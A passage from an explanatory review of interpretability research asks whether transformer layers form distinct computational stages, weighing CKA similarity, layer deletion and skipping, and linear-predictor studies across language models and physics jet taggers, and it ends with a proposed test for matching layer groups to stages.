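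**Residual sharpening.** Near the output, prediction neurons become rarer, suppression neurons become more common, and the updates from the small networks grow longer. Lad and colleagues also ran blocks of five layers with every layer repeated once. Repeating layers from the second half made the final predictions more concentrated. That could mean the model was just more confident in its mistakes, but repeating layers at about 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. The experiment tests a specific prediction by changing the model, but prediction neurons are most common at that same depth, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the fourth stage from that of the third.

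### Where the four-stage boundaries come from

| Boundary | Interventions | Other measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization to feature engineering | Only the first layer clearly stands out | Attention gradually becomes less local |
| Feature engineering to prediction ensembling | Deletions do little harm on either side | Probe accuracy peaks, entropy starts to fall and prediction neurons appear near the midpoint |
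| Prediction ensembling to residual sharpening | The last layer is sensitive in some models | Prediction neurons decline and suppression neurons increase in roughly the last tenth |

The measurements agree most on the boundary near the midpoint, where three different ones change, though none of them involves intervening on the layers. The last boundary is precise to within a tenth of the depth at best, or about five layers in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and about one in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small.

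CKA plays a small part in this work. Lad and colleagues computed it after seeing that deleting layers had different effects at the ends of a model and in the middle, and they found blocks of similar layers in several models. They used a version of CKA that corrects for a small number of inputs, but they don't list the edges of the blocks or compare them with the stage boundaries. The blocks are consistent with neighbouring layers sharing a kind of computation, but they could also arise if each layer added an unrelated update to a running sum.

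Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages may be active in one layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. If two stages overlap within a layer, no grouping of whole layers can separate them. The signs of these stages are also much stronger in some models than in others. The best Phi models have nearly 15% prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons per layer, several times the share in GPT-2 or Pythia, and the study doesn't isolate the reason.

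### Three phases in CAST

In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) instead use similarity to identify the phases. They find three blocks in a CKA matrix and call them feature extraction, compression and specialisation. They studied GPT-2, RoBERTa, and small Llama and DeepSeek models on 2,000 passages from Wikipedia.

Their second measurement is potentially more informative. For each layer, they fitted the linear map that best turns one layer's states into the next layer's, then counted the directions that the map preserves to a meaningful degree. A direction counts if the map stretches it by more than a set fraction of its largest stretch. GPT-2 has 768 directions in all:

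| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions | 683 | 740 | 728 | 323 | 357 | 384 | 419 | 468 | 540 | 628 | 711 | 756 |

The number of directions more than halves between layers 2 and 3, then rises gradually, by 27 to 88 per layer, until the end. So this measure supports a boundary between feature extraction and compression but doesn't clearly show where compression ends and specialisation begins.

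The first boundary is fairly robust to the settings. Changing the fraction moved the count at layer 3 between 64 and 507 but hardly changed the counts for the first two layers, so the count still dropped. The low-rank layers also appeared in all 20 resamples of the texts. However, when Fu and colleagues repeated the analysis with nonlinear features of the states, the counts stayed high throughout and GPT-2's compression became much weaker. "Compression" may therefore be a better description of the linear part of what these layers do than of the layers as a whole.

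The paper offers almost no independent evidence that the layer groups perform the functions they are named after. Fu and colleagues don't delete, swap or alter any layers. Their table for GPT-2 assigns "Syntax Analysis" to layers 3 and 4 and "Semantic Core" to layers 5 and 6, but it takes these roles from earlier research on BERT. That research is a doubtful basis for GPT-2, especially since their own results show that RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, has no such compression in the middle. They conclude that BERT-style models and text generators process information in fundamentally different ways, and if so, we can't assume that layers play the same roles in both.

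The three phases also don't line up with the four stages. Lad and colleagues also studied the 12-layer GPT-2, and they place the main change in the middle of the network at about layer 6. The number of directions rises only from 384 to 419 there. The sharp drop comes earlier, a quarter of the way through the network. Each boundary may mark something real, but the two studies find boundaries in different places, so neither confirms the other.

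### Equal progress in every layer

A network could also improve its prediction steadily, with no point at which prediction begins. He and Su, who proposed the law of data separation for image classifiers, later reported a similar pattern in language models in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2024). They fit a separate linear predictor of the next token to each layer's states and measured the remaining error. Each layer reduced that error by about the same factor. The pattern appeared in many open models, including RWKV and Mamba models, which are not transformers.

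For example, if 30 layers together halve the error, each one multiplies it by about 0.977. On this measure, layer 5 contributes as much as layer 25, and any division into stages is arbitrary. This directly challenges the second of the four stages, because Lad and colleagues list "little progress made towards next token prediction" as one of its signs.

The two findings can still both be correct, because they use different readouts. He and Su fit a new predictor at every layer, which can find useful information wherever it is. The logit lens always uses the final output step, which reads only certain directions. Here is an invented network of six layers in which the error of a new predictor falls by a fifth each time, while the information turns towards the directions that the output step reads:

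| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of a newly fitted predictor | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Angle to the direction the output step reads | 90° | 90° | 90° | 60° | 30° | 0° |
| Share of the signal the output step picks up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1 |

The first row has no boundary, and the last has a clear one after layer 3. If real models behave like this, the midpoint is where information about the next token takes on the form that the output needs. The first half would still make meaningful progress.

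In CAST, Fu and colleagues computed the entropy of intermediate predictions with both the logit lens and the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer so that its states match the form the output step expects. Entropy fell steadily with depth under both methods in all four models. This doesn't suggest a long first stage in which nothing happens to the prediction, although entropy could still fall faster at some depths than at others.

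A transformer could still have stages of computation even if every layer reduces the error by the same factor. One layer could lower the error by joining the pieces of a word and another by recalling a fact, and the two reductions could be the same size. As with data separation, the steps can also be unequal even when the line is nearly straight. But the law undermines any attempt to find the stages only from how much the prediction improves at each layer.

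### Skipping layers in the second half

If later layers build on earlier ones, removing an early layer should change what the later ones do. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) tested this by skipping layers in Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models and measuring the effect on later layers and on the final prediction. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had a much smaller effect on both than skipping one in the first half. Layers in the second half also contributed much less to the residual stream, with a clear change between the two halves.

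This is the best evidence from interventions for a boundary near the midpoint, and it comes from different models than the evidence for the four stages. A late layer has fewer layers after it to disturb, so its position alone could explain some of the difference, but position less easily explains the clear change in the middle.

The same result counts against the last two stages. If a sharpening layer pushes down wrong candidates that earlier layers have raised, then skipping one of those earlier layers should change what the sharpening layer does. If the effect is small, the late layers may mostly be making separate adjustments to the output that hardly depend on one another, so their order would matter little. That would explain why swapping neighbouring layers does so little harm, but it would also mean that these layers don't form a sequence of steps.

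Csordás, Manning and Potts also tested whether harder problems use more depth. To name the capital of the country where a certain author was born, a model has to find the country first and then its capital. If it did this one step at a time through its layers, questions with more steps should rely on later layers. They found no evidence of this. The result counts against the idea that a model finishes the difficult part of a problem in the second half of its layers, though it doesn't prove that models never compose answers one step at a time.

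In a further experiment, Csordás, Manning and Potts trained linear maps from the states of a shallow model to those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. This agrees with Lad and colleagues, who place their stages at similar relative depths in models of very different sizes. Spreading the computation may also blur the boundaries between stages as models grow, because a change that takes two layers in a small model could take eight in a large one.

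### Two clusters from the same weights

Grouping layers by similarity can produce a sharp boundary even where the layers on both sides have the same weights. In *Gated Recurrent Transformers*, Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi (2026) built a language model with one opening layer, a core of five layers that runs six times with the same weights, and five closing layers. After each pass, a small learned component called a gate controls how much of the core's output enters the state.

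The researchers compared the states before the first pass and after each of the six. By CKA, they form two clusters:

- The states before and after the first pass score 0.996 with each other.
- The states after passes 2 to 6 all score at least 0.907 with one another.
- Scores between the two clusters are only about 0.33 to 0.65.

Both clusters come from the same five layers, though in an ordinary transformer this pattern would look like strong evidence for two stages. The attention heads also keep their roles, so a head that attends to the previous token in the first pass still does so in the last. The passes differ in the state that the core receives and in how far the gate opens. The core's output stays about the same length throughout, but the change that the gate lets through shrinks from 17.6 to 6.5. ALBERT, whose layers also share their weights, similarly showed two groups.

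The same instructions can do different work on different inputs, so the clusters might still be stages in a loose sense. But the model's progress in predicting text doesn't follow them:

| Number of passes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (loss) | 5.29 | 3.77 | 3.14 | 2.68 |

The first pass brings the biggest improvement, although CKA shows little change. The loss falls by 1.52, so the probability of the correct token rises by a factor of about 4.6 on average. The second pass crosses the boundary between the clusters but raises that probability by a factor of only about 1.9. However, Hegazy and colleagues always trained the model with at least one pass, so the closing layers were never trained on the state before the first pass. This probably makes the first improvement look larger.

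They also compared these states with the layers of GPT-2 Large, which they had trained on the same data. The first cluster was most similar to layer 2 and the second to layer 11. None of the states had a similarity above 0.50 with any of GPT-2 Large's 36 layers after layer 20. Yet the two models had nearly the same average accuracy on nine benchmarks, 42.08% for the recurrent model and 42.05% for GPT-2 Large. The comparison left out the recurrent model's five closing layers, which may do some of what GPT-2 Large does after layer 20. Still, a model can apparently perform about as well as GPT-2 Large with at most a few layers producing the kind of representations found in almost half of that network.

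### Gradual change in particle physics

Some transformers have no visible layer groups. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?*, examined three 12-layer transformers that identify which jets come from top quarks, using three training runs of each. A jet is a spray of particles in a collider, and it can also come from more ordinary processes. The transformers are designed to respect the symmetry of special relativity, so their answer doesn't depend on how fast the observer is moving.

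The CKA matrices, computed on 5,000 jets, showed no sharp boundary in any of these models. Neighbouring layers were very similar, and early and late layers were less similar but still substantially so. All three models classified jets very well, with an average AUC of about 0.987 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), so a transformer can be accurate without developing blocks of similar layers.

Interventions on one of the models, L-GATr, also suggest gradual change. Part of its state is a set of vector-like channels that hold quantities with a direction, such as momentum. Agarwal and colleagues set these channels to zero at one layer at a time. The AUC fell most when they did this at the input, by 0.42 on average, and the drop shrank steadily with depth. The drop at the last layer had to be zero because the output step can't read these channels. The CKA matrices cover a different part of the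 state, so the two results show a similar general pattern, but neither is a direct test of the other.

The model's use of its channels varied much more between training runs. Setting the vector-like channels to zero in every layer lowered the AUC by 0.81 in one run and by 0.24 and 0.22 in the other two, although all three had reached almost the same accuracy. Two networks can therefore have similar overall performance and similarly smooth similarity matrices but rely on their channels differently.

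Jets have no split words to put back together and no next token to predict, so these models provide little evidence about whether language models have the four stages. The models do provide evidence against the broader idea that stacking transformer layers is enough to produce distinct groups.

### What would count as a match

To show that a layer group is a stage, a researcher needs a boundary that similarity scores identify and that also matters for the computation. The test has five parts:

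1. A similarity score locates the boundary at a particular layer, more sharply than accumulated updates alone would.
2. The researcher fixes that location before looking at any interventions.
3. Interventions have a different effect on the two sides, and the change comes at the boundary rather than a few layers away.
4. The result holds for other kinds of input.
5. It holds in networks trained again from other starting points.

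Fixing the location in advance matters because a deep network has many possible boundaries, and a researcher who has already seen the results can usually find a measurement that changes near one of them. Interventions matter too, because a clear similarity pattern can have a cause other than stages of computation. In the network trained on three sums, for example, the runs of similar representations crossed both known boundaries.

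| Study | Boundary from similarity | Fixed in advance | Effect of interventions | Other inputs | Repeated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | Blocks, without exact edges | No | Changes at the first layer and, in some models, the last | Mixed text and three benchmarks | Many models, but no repeated runs reported |
| Fu and colleagues | Three phases | No | Not tested | Resampled Wikipedia text | No |
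| Hegazy and colleagues | Between passes 1 and 2 | No | Not tested at the boundary | No | Not for the similarity analysis |
| Agarwal and colleagues | None | Not applicable | Declines steadily with depth | No | Three runs per model |

Csordás, Manning and Potts best meet the third requirement because they found an effect that differs between the first and second halves of the network in several model families. They weren't testing a boundary that CKA had already located, so their result supports a division near the middle but doesn't show that similarity scores can find it.

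Existing methods would allow a full test. A researcher could group one model's layers using half of the texts, record the boundaries, and then make a falsifiable prediction. If an early group is a detokenization stage, deleting one of its layers should harm the model's predictions much more after words split into several tokens than after single-token words. That difference should shrink abruptly at the predicted boundary, both in this model and in a second one trained from a different starting point. Evenly spaced boundaries would serve as a control, as they do for pruning.
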